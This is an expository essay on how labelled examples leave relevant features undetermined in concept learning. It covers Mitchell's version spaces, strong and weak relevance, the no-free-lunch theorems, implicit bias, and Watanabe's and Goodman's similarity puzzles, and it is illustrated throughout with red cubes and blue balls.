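# Feature relevance in concept learning and the role of prior specification

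## Why labelled examples leave the relevant features open

Concept learning is the task of inferring a rule that classifies new cases correctly from examples labelled as members or non-members of a class. A child does this when learning which animals are dogs, as does a spam filter trained on marked emails. The same problem arises in machine learning, the psychology of concepts and the philosophy of induction, which all study this task. Members usually differ from non-members in several ways at once, and each difference fits the labels, so the learner has to decide which differences matter. Prior specification is information about which differences matter that comes from outside the labelled examples.

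A learner watches someone set toy blocks on a table one at a time. Every red cube stays put, and every blue ball rolls off. These examples alone don't show whether a red ball or a blue cube would stay, because colour and shape have always varied together. Gordon and Desjardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, used almost the same blocks, with the colours swapped and size as a third property.

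Some terms, on this example. The *concept* is the way of sorting that the learner should acquire, here stable blocks against unstable ones. The *label* is the mark on each example, "stable" or "not stable". A *feature* is any property of a block that the learner could use, and this learner has two, shape and colour. A *hypothesis* is one candidate rule. Two shapes and two colours make four kinds of block, and there are $2^4 = 16$ ways of dividing four kinds into stable and unstable. Four of the sixteen agree with everything the learner has seen:

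| Hypothesis: a block is stable if it is... | Red cube (seen) | Blue ball (seen) | Red ball (unseen) | Blue cube (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cube | stable | not stable | not stable | stable |
| red | stable | not stable | stable | not stable |
| red and a cube | stable | not stable | not stable | not stable |
| red or a cube | stable | not stable | stable | stable |

Each unseen block is stable under exactly two of the four rules, so a vote among the rules ends in a tie. More examples of the same sort do not help, because all four rules would still fit a thousand red cubes and a thousand blue balls.

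Tom Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* defines the *version space* as the set of all hypotheses that the learner can express and that agree with every training example. In this account, learning means eliminating hypotheses from that set. The best block to try next is one that half of the surviving hypotheses classify as stable, because either result then removes half of them. For example, if a blue cube stays put, "a cube" and "red or a cube" survive, and a red ball decides between those two. Two well-chosen blocks are therefore enough to identify the right hypothesis, even when two thousand badly chosen ones were not.

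*Inductive bias* is anything other than agreement with the examples that makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another. Mitchell proved that a learner with no bias can never break ties like the one above. Gordon and Desjardins distinguish a representational bias, which fixes the hypotheses a learner can express, from a procedural bias, which fixes the order in which it searches them. Both can strongly affect the result without being noticed. Suppose the learner can join features with "and" but not with "or", as in the rule language of Mitchell's chapter. It can no longer express "red or a cube", so three rules remain, and the vote on each unseen block is now two to one for "not stable". The learner has seen no new blocks, so this result comes from the language, and it is wrong for the blue cube.

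Stability in this example depends on shape, so shape is an *essential* feature. Colour is an *incidental* feature because it matches the label in the examples, but membership does not depend on it. The rule "red" is a *shortcut* that works on every training block but fails on a red ball. Someone could tell the learner to ignore colour without knowing the rule, and that would be prior specification. Gordon and Desjardins describe an engineer facing 200 features who knows which 50 are relevant but does not know the concept. They class this knowledge as a bias and point out that tagging 50 features is far less work than tagging every hypothesis built from them.

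The same ambiguity arises in real data. Because real data are noisy, statisticians often use a looser counterpart to the version space called the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model in some class whose fit is close to the best. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes how analysts can report a variable's importance as a range across the whole set. For the blocks, the importance of shape would range from none (under "red") to total (under "a cube").

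A system can also label every example correctly while misreading the input. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a system that must recognise two bits, given the rule that the label is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. If the system reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, it still gets every label right. If the label were the sum of the bits, the same swap would cause errors, because the system would label two zeros as 2 instead of 0. How much the labels leave open therefore depends on the task as well as on the number of examples.

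### Three senses of "relevant"

People who ask which features are relevant may be asking any of three questions, and the blocks give different answers to each.

Someone who asks which features are relevant may want to know which ones help predict the label. In the learner's data, colour and shape both do this perfectly. They may instead want to know which features are causally connected to the label. Shape is, because a ball on a table has nothing to stop it rolling, while colour makes no difference. Or they may be asking which features belong to the meaning of the concept. Neither does here, because "stable" means something like "stays where you set it down", and a person could understand the word without having noticed that cubes are stable and balls are not. By contrast, having six square faces is part of what "cube" means, and it would be odd to say that the faces *cause* the block to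 be a cube.

Much of the disagreement about feature relevance comes from switching between these senses of "relevant". Writers in machine learning often call a feature "spurious" because it is not relevant to the task. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), Bell and Wang found that this is one of four standards in use, mostly without a definition.

### Strong and weak relevance

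Only the predictive sense has a standard definition in terms of probabilities alone. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, gave it in two grades. Let $Y$ be the label, $X_i$ one feature, and $S_i$ the set of all the other features. Then $X_i$ is *strongly relevant* if there are values $x_i$, $s_i$ and $y$, with $p(X_i=x_i, S_i=s_i)>0$, such that

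$$p(Y=y \mid X_i=x_i, S_i=s_i) \neq p(Y=y \mid S_i=s_i).$$

In words, the feature adds information even when all the others are known. It is *weakly relevant* if it fails that test but passes it when some smaller set $S_i'$ of the other features replaces $S_i$. A feature that is neither strongly nor weakly relevant is *irrelevant*.

Relevance was split into two grades, strong and weak, because the definitions then in use gave silly results. The test case has five yes-or-no features. $X_4$ is always the opposite of $X_2$, $X_5$ is always the opposite of $X_3$, and the label is 1 exactly when $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ. All five features were irrelevant under one older definition, which required a relevant feature to be informative by itself, and all five were relevant under another. Under the new definitions, $X_1$ is strongly relevant, $X_2$ and $X_4$ are weakly relevant (a learner needs one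 of them, and either will do), and $X_3$ and $X_5$ are irrelevant, which seems right.

Peter Turney, in *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, classifies features differently. A *primary* feature is informative about the label by itself, a *contextual* feature is informative only in combination with others, and an irrelevant feature is never informative. In recognising spoken vowels, the sound spectrum is primary, the speaker's accent is contextual and the speaker's hair colour is irrelevant. A strongly relevant feature can also be contextual, as $X_1$ is in the five-feature case, because by itself it leaves the two labels equally likely.

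Suppose that every cube in the blocks example is red and every ball is blue. Shape is not strongly relevant, because it adds nothing once the learner knows the colour. Colour also adds nothing once the learner knows the shape. Each is informative by itself, so both are weakly relevant and both are primary. Colour is in effect a duplicate of shape, and Turney points out that adding an exact duplicate of a strongly relevant feature makes both only weakly relevant. Painting the blocks this way therefore changes shape from strongly to weakly relevant, even though shape affects rolling exactly as before.

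A cleverer definition of the same type will not help, because the probabilities are symmetrical. Swapping "cube" with "red" and "ball" with "blue" throughout leaves every probability unchanged. Any measure calculated from these probabilities alone must therefore give shape and colour the same score, so it cannot show which one is essential.

Exact copies of a feature are admittedly rare. If a few cubes are blue and a few balls are red, and the learner sees both features clearly, shape becomes strongly relevant while colour remains only weakly relevant, as one would hope. John and colleagues describe such a case, in which an incidental feature matches the label 75% of the time. Standard decision-tree programs selected it and built worse trees. A procedure that dropped features one by one, keeping each change that improved accuracy on held-out examples, reduced the error from 18.8% to zero.

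But that solution depended on examples in which the incidental feature did not match the label. With the original blocks, the held-out examples would be more red cubes and blue balls, and all four rules would score 100% on them. Even when there are exceptions, they may not be enough to rule out the incidental feature. Suppose that there are as many cubes as balls, that 90% of cubes are red and 90% of balls are blue, and that the learner's camera misreads the shape one time in five, regardless of colour. A block that looks like a cube is then stable with probability 0.8. If it also looks red, the probability rises to about 0.97. Colour now counts as strongly relevant, and a learner restricted to one feature would do better to choose colour (right 90% of the time) than shape (80%).

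A finite sample adds a further problem, because the definitions refer to true probabilities and a learner has only frequencies. Turney notes that nearly every feature will look primary by chance alone, unless one ignores differences below some threshold. John and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a program searches medical records for the smallest set of features sufficient to determine the label. It will pick the patient's social security number, because each number belongs to one patient and so to one diagnosis. The resulting rule fits the records perfectly but cannot predict the diagnosis of a new patient.

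A strongly relevant feature also need not be a cause of the label. Pellet and Elisseeff (2008), in *Using Markov Blankets for Causal Structure Learning*, proved that, under an assumption called faithfulness, the strongly relevant features are the label's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. (Faithfulness requires, roughly, that every statistical independence in the data reflects the causal structure; an exact copy of a feature violates it.) If shape predicted stability only imperfectly, a thud on the floor would be strongly relevant to whether the block had stayed on the table, and so would the news that somebody had just dropped a book, since that could also have caused the thud.

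*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) reports that fitted models given a feature and a near-copy of it rely mainly on one of the two. In boosted decision trees, the near-copy was inactive in 72% of cases. Because the copy was not exact, the data may have slightly favoured one feature. If the copy were exact, the data could not favour either, and the choice would depend entirely on the learner's inductive bias.

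### Facts and conventions

We can settle whether colour matters for stability by setting a blue cube on the table, without asking the people who use the word "stable". If they all expected the cube to roll off, they would be wrong.

The same four rules fit if the label is a newly coined word, so that someone points at the red cubes and says "dax", then points at the blue balls and says "not a dax". But here the learner can't find out whether the blue cube is a dax by weighing it, rolling it or sawing it in half, because that depends on what the users of the word mean by it. Mitchell's chapter allows the learner to query either an experiment (building a bridge to see whether it stands) or a teacher, and the two are interchangeable for shrinking a version space. However, a teacher who answers questions about bridges is reporting facts about bridges and can be mistaken, while the users of "dax",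 taken together, can hardly be mistaken about what a dax is. They may never have decided whether blue cubes count, in which case there is no answer yet for the learner to find.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Real Essence* explains that John Locke separated a thing's real essence, the hidden constitution that produces its observable qualities, from its nominal essence, the idea by which people define the sort. The two differ for gold but are the same for a triangle, so anyone who knows the definition of a triangle knows its whole essence. Locke argued that gold's real essence still does not settle how we classify it, because objects resemble one another in far too many ways and only people can select the resemblances that count.

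Many concepts depend partly on the world and partly on human interests. The encyclopedia's entry *Natural Kinds* (2008) contrasts zinc, a grouping that most philosophers would credit to the world, with culinary vegetables and cars made in Germany, which are not arbitrary groupings but reflect human interests. Jade seemed to be the first sort until chemistry established that it was two distinct minerals. The people who use the word still had to decide whether to call both minerals jade.

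Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Disguised Queries* (2008) describes a factory where workers sort blue eggs, or "bleggs", from red cubes, or "rubes". About 98% of the blue eggs contain vanadium and the rest contain palladium, but nearly all of them glow in the dark, whichever metal they contain. Whether a blue egg containing palladium counts as a blegg depends on the purpose of the sorting. It doesn't count for someone who wants vanadium, but it may as well count for someone who wants to know whether it will glow. Once the purpose is fixed, the answer is a matter of fact, and this seems the right way to think about most concepts that people want learned. Even whether a block is "stable" depends on which table is chosen and how hard a nudge the block has to survive.

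When the labelled examples fit both "cube" and "red", something else has to decide between them, and there are four main views of what does. One is that people's theories and purposes decide, so a learner who knows why round things roll and what the blocks are for never seriously considers colour. Another is that a general preference for simple rules is enough, whatever the subject. A third is based on causes, and the relevant features are those whose relation to the label stays the same when the setting changes, as shape's would with a differently painted box of blocks. The fourth is that earlier learning decides, so a learner for whom shape has mattered in many previous tasks will expect it to matter in the next one.

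## The view that data alone can never decide

All four views assume that a learner needs something beyond the examples. The blocks are weak evidence for this, since someone chose them so that colour and shape always varied together, and a learner with more varied examples might have needed nothing else. Tom Mitchell gave a general argument in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He showed that a learner with no inductive bias has exactly as much reason to classify an unseen case one way as the other, however many and varied the cases it has seen.

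### Mitchell's argument

Suppose we describe a block by whether it is red, cubic, large, wooden, and shiny. These five yes-or-no features make $2^5 = 32$ kinds of block. A concept is any subset of these kinds, so there are $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible concepts. A learner that excluded any of them before seeing an example would be biased toward the rest. An unbiased learner therefore starts with all 4.3 billion and drops one only when an example contradicts it.

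If a surviving subset includes a kind of block, $x$, that the learner has not seen, removing $x$ gives another surviving subset, because the two differ only on $x$ and no example has tested $x$. Adding $x$ to a surviving subset that lacks it also gives a surviving subset. The surviving subsets therefore form pairs that differ only on $x$, and exactly half of them include it. For example, after the learner has seen ten kinds of block, $2^{22}$ subsets survive (about 4.2 million), and they split evenly on each of the 22 unseen kinds. Mitchell compared such a learner to a program that stores its examples and looks them up when asked.

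Choosing the examples well does not help either. An example of any unseen kind halves an unbiased learner's version space, so no unseen kind is a better choice than another, and the learner must see all 32 kinds to narrow $2^{32}$ subsets to one. Two more blocks settled the case of the red cubes and blue balls only because just two kinds were left to see.

Things look very different for a learner that can express only rules joined by "and". Such a rule can require a feature, forbid it or ignore it, so there are $3^5 = 243$ rules, which cover about one in 18 million of the subsets. Four blocks can be enough for this learner:

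- A red, cubic, large, wooden, shiny block is a member. Of the 243 rules, 32 accept it.
- A block that is large and wooden but has none of the other three features is also a member. Four rules survive: "large", "wooden", "large and wooden", and the rule that accepts everything.
- A block with every feature except being large is not a member, which leaves "large" and "large and wooden".
- A block with every feature except being wooden is not a member, which leaves only "large and wooden".

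The learner can now label the other 28 kinds. An unbiased learner that had seen the same four blocks would still have 268 million possible subsets, evenly split on each of those 28 kinds. The extra confidence comes entirely from the rule language, and it may be misplaced. If the true concept were "large and wooden, unless it is red and dull", the four blocks would have had the same labels. The learner would then mislabel large, wooden, red, dull blocks, and it could not detect the error from the four blocks it had seen.

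If shininess is irrelevant to a concept, the shiny and dull versions of a block always have the same label. Only $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ of the 4.3 billion subsets have that property. An unbiased learner cannot conclude that shininess is irrelevant until it has seen both versions of all 16 combinations of the other features, and by then no blocks are left to predict. If someone tells the learner that only size and material matter, it has four kinds of block and 16 possible concepts to consider, and one labeled example of each kind is enough to identify the concept.

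Prior specification can help a great deal, but it is not always enough. The engineer in Gordon and Desjardins's example knew which 50 of 200 features were relevant. If those 50 are yes-or-no features, they still allow about $10^{15}$ combinations of values, so the learner needs some further bias to generalize from the examples it sees.

Mitchell thought that learning was still possible but that a bias needed justification, and he listed five sources of bias that he considered justifiable. One is factual knowledge of the domain, such as that round things roll. Another is the intended use of the concept. If wrongly accepting a case is much worse than wrongly rejecting one, the learner should prefer the narrower of two rules that fit. A learner may also know something about where its examples come from, as pupils do when they assume that a teacher has put the lessons in a sensible order. The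 last two sources are a preference for simple and general rules, which people seem to have, and analogy with concepts learned earlier.

Mitchell illustrated analogy with a program that learns to recognise structures built from blocks, such as arches and towers. If the age of the blocks had hardly ever mattered for earlier structures, the program could learn to ignore age. He thought this was reasonable only assuming that people would use the new concepts in much the same way as the old ones.

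This list already covers most of the topics in the later debate, namely knowledge and purposes, simplicity, and earlier learning. The only topic missing is stability across settings, unless that counts as factual knowledge.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Mitchell's count concerns votes in a version space, and few practical programs even keep one. The *no-free-lunch theorems* extend its conclusion, on average, to every method that turns labelled examples into predictions. David Wolpert published the best-known version in 1996. Schaffer (1994) had already built on a draft of it in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, which states that good performance in some learning situations must come with equally bad performance in others.

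*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who eats a bowl of oatmeal every day and wants to predict whether it will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell. Each feature has two values, so there are eight kinds of bowl and $2^8 = 256$ ways to divide them into tasty and not tasty. The eater has tried six kinds, and none was tasty. That leaves two untried kinds and four possibilities. The table shows how many mistakes three different learners would make.

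| Which untried bowls are really tasty | Learner guesses "neither" | Learner guesses "both" | Learner guesses "only the second" |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| only the first | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| only the second | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth possible guess, "only the first", gives the same average. However a learner arrives at its guess, it makes no mistakes in one of the four possibilities, one mistake in two of them and two mistakes in the other. Someone who expects more bad oatmeal after six bad bowls does no better on average than someone who feels that a tasty one is due.

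Nothing here depended on how the first six bowls tasted. There are 64 ways they could have tasted, each leaving four possibilities for the other two, and the average is the same every time. It is therefore also the same over all 256 possibilities together:

$$\mathbf{E}_{f \sim \mathcal{U}}\left[L_{\bar{S}}(A(S))\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here $f$ is the true labelling, $A$ is any learning algorithm, $S$ is its labelled sample, and $L_{\bar{S}}$ is the share of unseen cases that it gets wrong. $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every labelling the same probability. Wolpert and Schaffer proved the corresponding result for noisy labels. (Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, from the 1960s, uses a similar count, and Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour "grue" is a close relative.)

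Cross-validation, the standard way of choosing between learning algorithms, holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the one that predicts the held-back part best. *Anti*-cross-validation keeps the one that predicts it worst. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that both procedures are rules for getting from data to predictions, so the theorem covers both, and they perform equally well on average. The theorem also covers the procedure that John and colleagues used to remove an incidental feature, which kept whichever changes improved accuracy on held-out examples. It worked very well on their data, but without assumptions it can't be proved better than keeping the changes that reduced accuracy.

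*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example of what is missing from the common reply that learners should stick to a small class of rules because such a class is unlikely to fit the data by luck. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. The learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and has to guess what 0 gives. There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit (about 288 quintillion), and each of the 19 possible answers comes from exactly $19^{15}$ of them.

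Nearly everyone guesses $f_1(x) = x$, so that 0 gives 0. But the function

$$f_2(x) = x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9 \pmod{19}$$

also fits, and by that rule 0 gives 9. (The "mod 19" means that one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 19.) The straight-line functions $a_1x + a_0$, which include $f_1$, form a class of $19^2 = 361$. So do the functions $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$, which include $f_2$. The two classes are equally small, so smallness cannot be the reason for choosing the straight lines. One wants to object that somebody cooked up the second class to fit the data, which is true, but a learner that finds it contrived already has a view about which functions are natural.

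Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same difficulty arises if the learner tries to acquire that view from earlier problems. Each whole problem can be treated as a single case, with its complete solution as the label. Learning from past problems what to expect of the next one is then an ordinary learning problem, so the same count applies. If each problem has $k^n$ possible solutions, then after any number of solved problems the continuations divide evenly among all $k^n$ solutions of the next.

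Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to evolution. Imagine an enormous population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps every number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day, only the creatures that return the right number survive. After three days, every survivor is right about 4, 8 and 11. If the original creatures were a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors do no better than chance on day four. Selection can strengthen a bias already in the population, but it cannot create one. The researchers think that real evolution did start with a bias, because simple molecular machinery produces some functions far more often than others.

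### The assumption behind the average

The bottom row of the oatmeal table gives the four possibilities equal weight, which is the same as assuming that a fair coin toss decided whether each kind of bowl would be tasty. Nobody can predict the seventh toss from the first six. Rao and colleagues (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted Schaffer's law as mathematics but held that its way of adding up performance is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Learning is impossible by definition in such a universe, so it is of little interest that all learners perform equally badly there.

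Wolpert has two replies. One is that he never believed in the uniform distribution and uses it only as a tool. In his own analysis, a learner's results depend on two separate things. When labels are free of noise, his formula comes to:

$$P(c \mid d) = \sum_{f}\sum_{h} M_{c,d}(f,h)\; P(f \mid d)\; P(h \mid d).$$

Here $d$ is the training data, $c$ is the error on unseen cases, $h$ is the rule the learner chooses, and $f$ is the true rule. $P(h \mid d)$ is the probability that the learner chooses $h$ given the data, $P(f \mid d)$ is the probability that $f$ is the true rule given the data, and $M$ records which pairs of $h$ and $f$ produce the error $c$. A learner does well when the rules it tends to choose match the rules that are likely to be true. Neither the learner alone nor the data alone guarantees a match. This conclusion seems right, and it does not require all labellings to be equally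 likely.

Wolpert has a more ambitious reply to critics who insist that the real distribution over labellings is not uniform. He proved that the algorithms tie again if one averages over all the non-uniform distributions, so a critic who wants to defend a particular algorithm must argue for a particular distribution, not just reject the uniform one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the new average has the same flaw as the old one, since it weights all distributions equally and nobody has given a reason for that. They think it is up to Wolpert to give one. They also ask why anyone should accept that learning problems are drawn from a distribution at all.

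They seem to have the stronger argument about the slogan "all learning algorithms are equivalent". But Wolpert is still right that a non-uniform world does not by itself favour the algorithms people happen to use, since it could be full of regularities that those algorithms consistently get wrong.

A weaker theorem avoids the dispute. Every algorithm that takes only data does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. In the oatmeal example, if both bowls are tasty, a learner that guesses "neither" gets everything wrong and one that guesses "both" gets everything right. In a standard textbook version by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, any learner that sees at most half of the possible cases has an expected error above a quarter in some situation where another learner makes no errors. These theorems don't average over situations, so they hold however likely each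 situation is.

The usual theorem requires cases to be spread widely enough that the learner misses many of them, so it doesn't apply when a few kinds of case make up nearly all the data (low Rényi entropy). *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) proves a version for this situation. Someone who gets one of the same six kinds of oatmeal almost every morning can do well from memory, but memory doesn't help with the other two kinds.

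Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, goes further without using probabilities over situations. His learner is shown an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and predicts each next digit. It succeeds if, from some point on, its predictions are always right. When it succeeds on a string, the digits up to that point determine the rest, because the learner's own predictions give every later digit. Each finite beginning leads to just one such continuation, and there are only countably many finite beginnings, so the learner can succeed on only countably many strings. There are uncountably many strings, so in that sense its failures vastly outnumber its successes.

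Belot also proves that every learner has an "evil twin", which always predicts the opposite digit and succeeds only on strings where the original learner fails. For every learner there is also a better one, which succeeds on all the same strings and on others too. This contradicts the idea that all learners are equal, because some are strictly better than others, although none is best.

The uncountably many failures are less worrying than they sound, because being more numerous does not make them more likely. When Belot allows the learner occasional mistakes, it succeeds on uncountably many strings too, so he has to compare successes and failures by a topological measure of size. By that measure the successes are still negligible, or *meagre*. But as Belot notes, any probability distribution over the strings gives probability 1 to some meagre set, so a set can be negligible in his sense and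 still be nearly certain to contain the string that turns up. The evil twin and the better learner are more telling, because they do not depend on any way of comparing sizes.

### Algorithms that take a model as well as data

Learning theorists have proved that some methods are better than others, which seems at first to conflict with no-free-lunch theorems, strong or weak. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain the apparent conflict by distinguishing two kinds of algorithm. A *data-only* algorithm is a fixed rule from data to predictions, and the no-free-lunch theorems are about algorithms of this kind. A *model-dependent* algorithm takes both data and a model, which is a class of rules or a set of prior probabilities that the user supplies. Because the user's assumptions go into the model, the algorithm can be a good way of using data whatever those assumptions are.

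The plainest example is *empirical risk minimisation*. The user supplies a class of rules $\mathcal{F}$, and the algorithm picks the rule in it that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. If the class is finite and there are $n$ examples, drawn independently from the same source as future cases, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

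$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |\mathcal{F}|}{2n}}.$$

With 20 yes-or-no features, there are $3^{20}$ "and" rules, about 3.5 billion, and for 1,000 examples the formula gives 0.10. The algorithm's error rate will therefore be, on average, within about ten percentage points of the best "and" rule's, no matter what the true concept is. If the class instead contains every subset of the roughly one million kinds of case, as an unbiased learner's must, the formula gives 19, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. This result agrees with Mitchell's conclusion about unbiased learners.

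Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare empirical risk minimisation with *anti*-empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule with the most training mistakes. By the same mathematics, this method comes close to the *worst* rule in the class. It would be odd to call the two methods equally justified. They do perform equally well under Wolpert's uniform distribution, but only because the learner's choice of rule makes no difference there. If the class is small relative to the data, its best and worst rules will both be wrong about half the time.

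Wolpert objects that guarantees of this kind measure the wrong thing. They usually include mistakes on cases the learner has already seen. They also hold the true rule fixed and average over possible data, whereas a real learner knows its data and not the true rule. The first objection matters little in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that with 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally common, and fewer than a million examples, including the seen cases changes the expected error by less than about one in a million. The second objection is part of a long-standing dispute between Bayesian and other statisticians, and it does mean that the guarantees cannot be read as promises about a particular set of data.

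The guarantee of empirical risk minimisation has a more serious limit when the question is which feature is relevant. If the red cubes and blue balls all come from one factory, and future blocks will too, the rules "red" and "a cube" both have zero error on present and future blocks. Empirical risk minimisation may return either rule, and its guarantee holds for both. The guarantee covers only future cases from the same source, so it doesn't apply to a red ball from elsewhere. To choose shape over colour, the modeller has to build that choice into the model, for example by leaving colour out.

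So the user still has to justify the model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) extends the point to structural risk minimisation, a method that uses a series of increasingly rich classes and penalises the richer ones. Someone has to choose the series, and the guarantees are relative to that choice. A user who defends a model by pointing to past experience is making another inference, whose assumptions need justifying in turn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this regress and think it soon leads beyond machine learning to David Hume's eighteenth-century problem of how anyone can justify expecting the future to resemble the past.

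They do borrow a point from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume had slipped from "every inference needs some assumption" to "there is some assumption that every inference needs". The no-free-lunch theorems can be misread in the same way. They show that a learner needs a bias to learn about mushrooms and a bias to learn about oatmeal, but it does not follow that the two biases must be the same, or that anyone must first defend a general principle about the orderliness of nature.

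### What the proofs leave open

A learner that goes beyond its examples must have some bias, and hardly anyone now disputes this. The proofs do not show that a person must supply the bias or that it must be tailored to the task, though people still read them that way.

The learner with 243 rules is a counterexample to the second claim. Its language treats all five features alike and would be the same for classifying mushrooms, yet four blocks were enough for it to single out size and material. Ebtekar and colleagues insist that data cannot supply the first bias, but the one they propose, a preference for short computer programs, is meant to serve for every task.

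A learning method can also have a bias that nobody chose. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admitted in 2021 that deep neural networks fit their distinction badly, and the difficulty remains. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses a well-known 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the training images in a standard set random labels. Networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, yet the same networks did well on new images when trained on the real labels. A class of rules that can fit random labels excludes almost nothing, so most of the bias must lie elsewhere, probably in the training method. For linear models, which add up weighted features, Zhang and colleagues proved that when many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, the standard training method settles on the set with the smallest sum of squares. Sterkenburg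 and colleagues call such a bias *implicit*, because nobody designed the method to have it.

If cube, red and stable are coded as $+1$, and ball, blue and not stable as $-1$, then any two weights that add up to 1 fit the red cubes and blue balls perfectly. This bias selects the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is ½ for shape and ½ for colour. A red ball then scores $-½ + ½ = 0$, which is a tie. Because shape and colour are interchangeable in these examples, a bias that treats the two features alike can lead to "red and a cube" or "red or a cube", but never to "a cube" rather than "red".

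Now suppose that whoever prepared the data recorded colour as $+2$ and $-2$. The smallest weights that fit are 0.2 for shape and 0.4 for colour. A red ball scores $-0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6$, so the learner predicts that it will stay put, in effect treating colour as the feature that matters. As Mitchell said, the learner needed something outside the labels to break the tie, and an arbitrary choice of scale was enough.

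## The view that people's theories and purposes decide

A learner that relies on colour rather than shape because someone recorded colour on a larger scale has chosen for a bad reason. Most people who watched red cubes stay put and blue balls roll off would choose shape for a better reason, since they know that round things roll. Some philosophers and psychologists conclude from cases like this that no feature is relevant in itself, and that features become relevant only through what people believe and want.

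Much of the case for theories and purposes consists of arguments against the obvious alternative, that the things themselves determine which features are relevant. On that view, some things are simply more alike than others, so a learner can group the ones that are most alike and treat whatever they share as relevant.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, named after Hans Christian Andersen's story, is the most exact of these arguments. By Watanabe's count, a duckling and a swan have as much in common as two swans do.

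Suppose that two things are alike to the extent that they share properties, and treat each property as the class of things that have it. With $n$ objects, each object can be in a class or out of it, so there are $2^n$ possible classes. Now take any two objects and count the classes that contain both. Those two are in, and each of the other $n-2$ objects can be in or out, so the number of shared classes is

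$$2^{n-2}.$$

Every pair of objects shares the same number of classes, exactly a quarter of the total. Counting differences doesn't help either, because for every pair, half of the classes contain only one of the two objects.

The four kinds of block make a small example. There are 16 classes, so any two kinds should share four.

| Pair | Classes that contain both |
|---|---|
| Red cube and red ball | "red"; "red or a cube"; "red or a ball"; "any block" |
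| Red cube and blue ball | "a red cube or a blue ball"; "red or a ball"; "blue or a cube"; "any block" |

How many properties two blocks share depends on which properties are treated as basic. If only colour and shape count, a red cube shares one property with a red ball and none with a blue ball. If we call a block "matched" when it is a red cube or a blue ball, and "unmatched" otherwise, we can describe blocks by shape and matching instead. A red cube and a blue ball then share a property, since both are matched, while a red cube and a red ball share none. It is natural to see "red" as a real property and "matched" as a contrivance, but someone who uses this second vocabulary can still pick out the red blocks, as matched cubes and unmatched balls.

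To make some pairs more alike than others, one has to give the classes different weights. If $w(C)$ is the weight of class $C$, the similarity of two objects $a$ and $b$ is

$$s(a,b) = \sum_{C \,\ni\, a,\,b} w(C),$$

where the sum covers every class that contains both. Equal weights make all pairs equally similar, much as the uniform distribution makes all learners equally good in the no-free-lunch theorems. With a weight of 1 for "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" and 0 for everything else, the usual judgements come back.

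The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the same count in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), and added that in an infinite universe all the totals are infinite and equal. He considered weighting properties by their importance, but thought importance varies too much with context and interest to support the fixed distinctions philosophers want from similarity.

That last step goes beyond the theorem, which shows only that the weights have to come from somewhere. Human interests are one possible source, but a preference for short descriptions or the causal structure of the world could also supply them. An older argument by Goodman raises a problem for the appeal to short descriptions.

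### Green, grue and entrenchment

In the 1950s Goodman invented a colour word, "grue". Choose a date in the future, such as the start of 2050. A thing is grue if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2050 and it is blue. (Nothing has to change colour in order to be grue.)

Every emerald examined so far was green and, because it was examined before 2050, also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well. They disagree about an emerald first examined in 2051, which would be green under the first and blue under the second. With the blocks, a learner could separate colour from shape by looking for a blue cube, but no emerald examined today can separate green from grue. In 2050, somebody can define a similar word with a later date.

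Most people's first objection is that "grue" is a complicated word with a date in its definition, while "green" is a simple one. Goodman answered it with a companion word, "bleen". A thing is bleen if someone examines it before 2050 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. The four words then line up like this:

| | Someone examines it before 2050 | Nobody examines it before 2050 |
|---|---|---|
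| A green thing is | grue | bleen |
| A blue thing is | bleen | grue |

If someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen had to learn the word "green" from a definition, it would be "grue if someone examines it before 2050, and otherwise bleen". To this person, "green" would be the complicated word because its definition includes a date. A rule looks simple to people who already use the vocabulary it is stated in. Similarly, "matched" looks contrived to people who think in colours, and the reverse would be true for people who think in matches.

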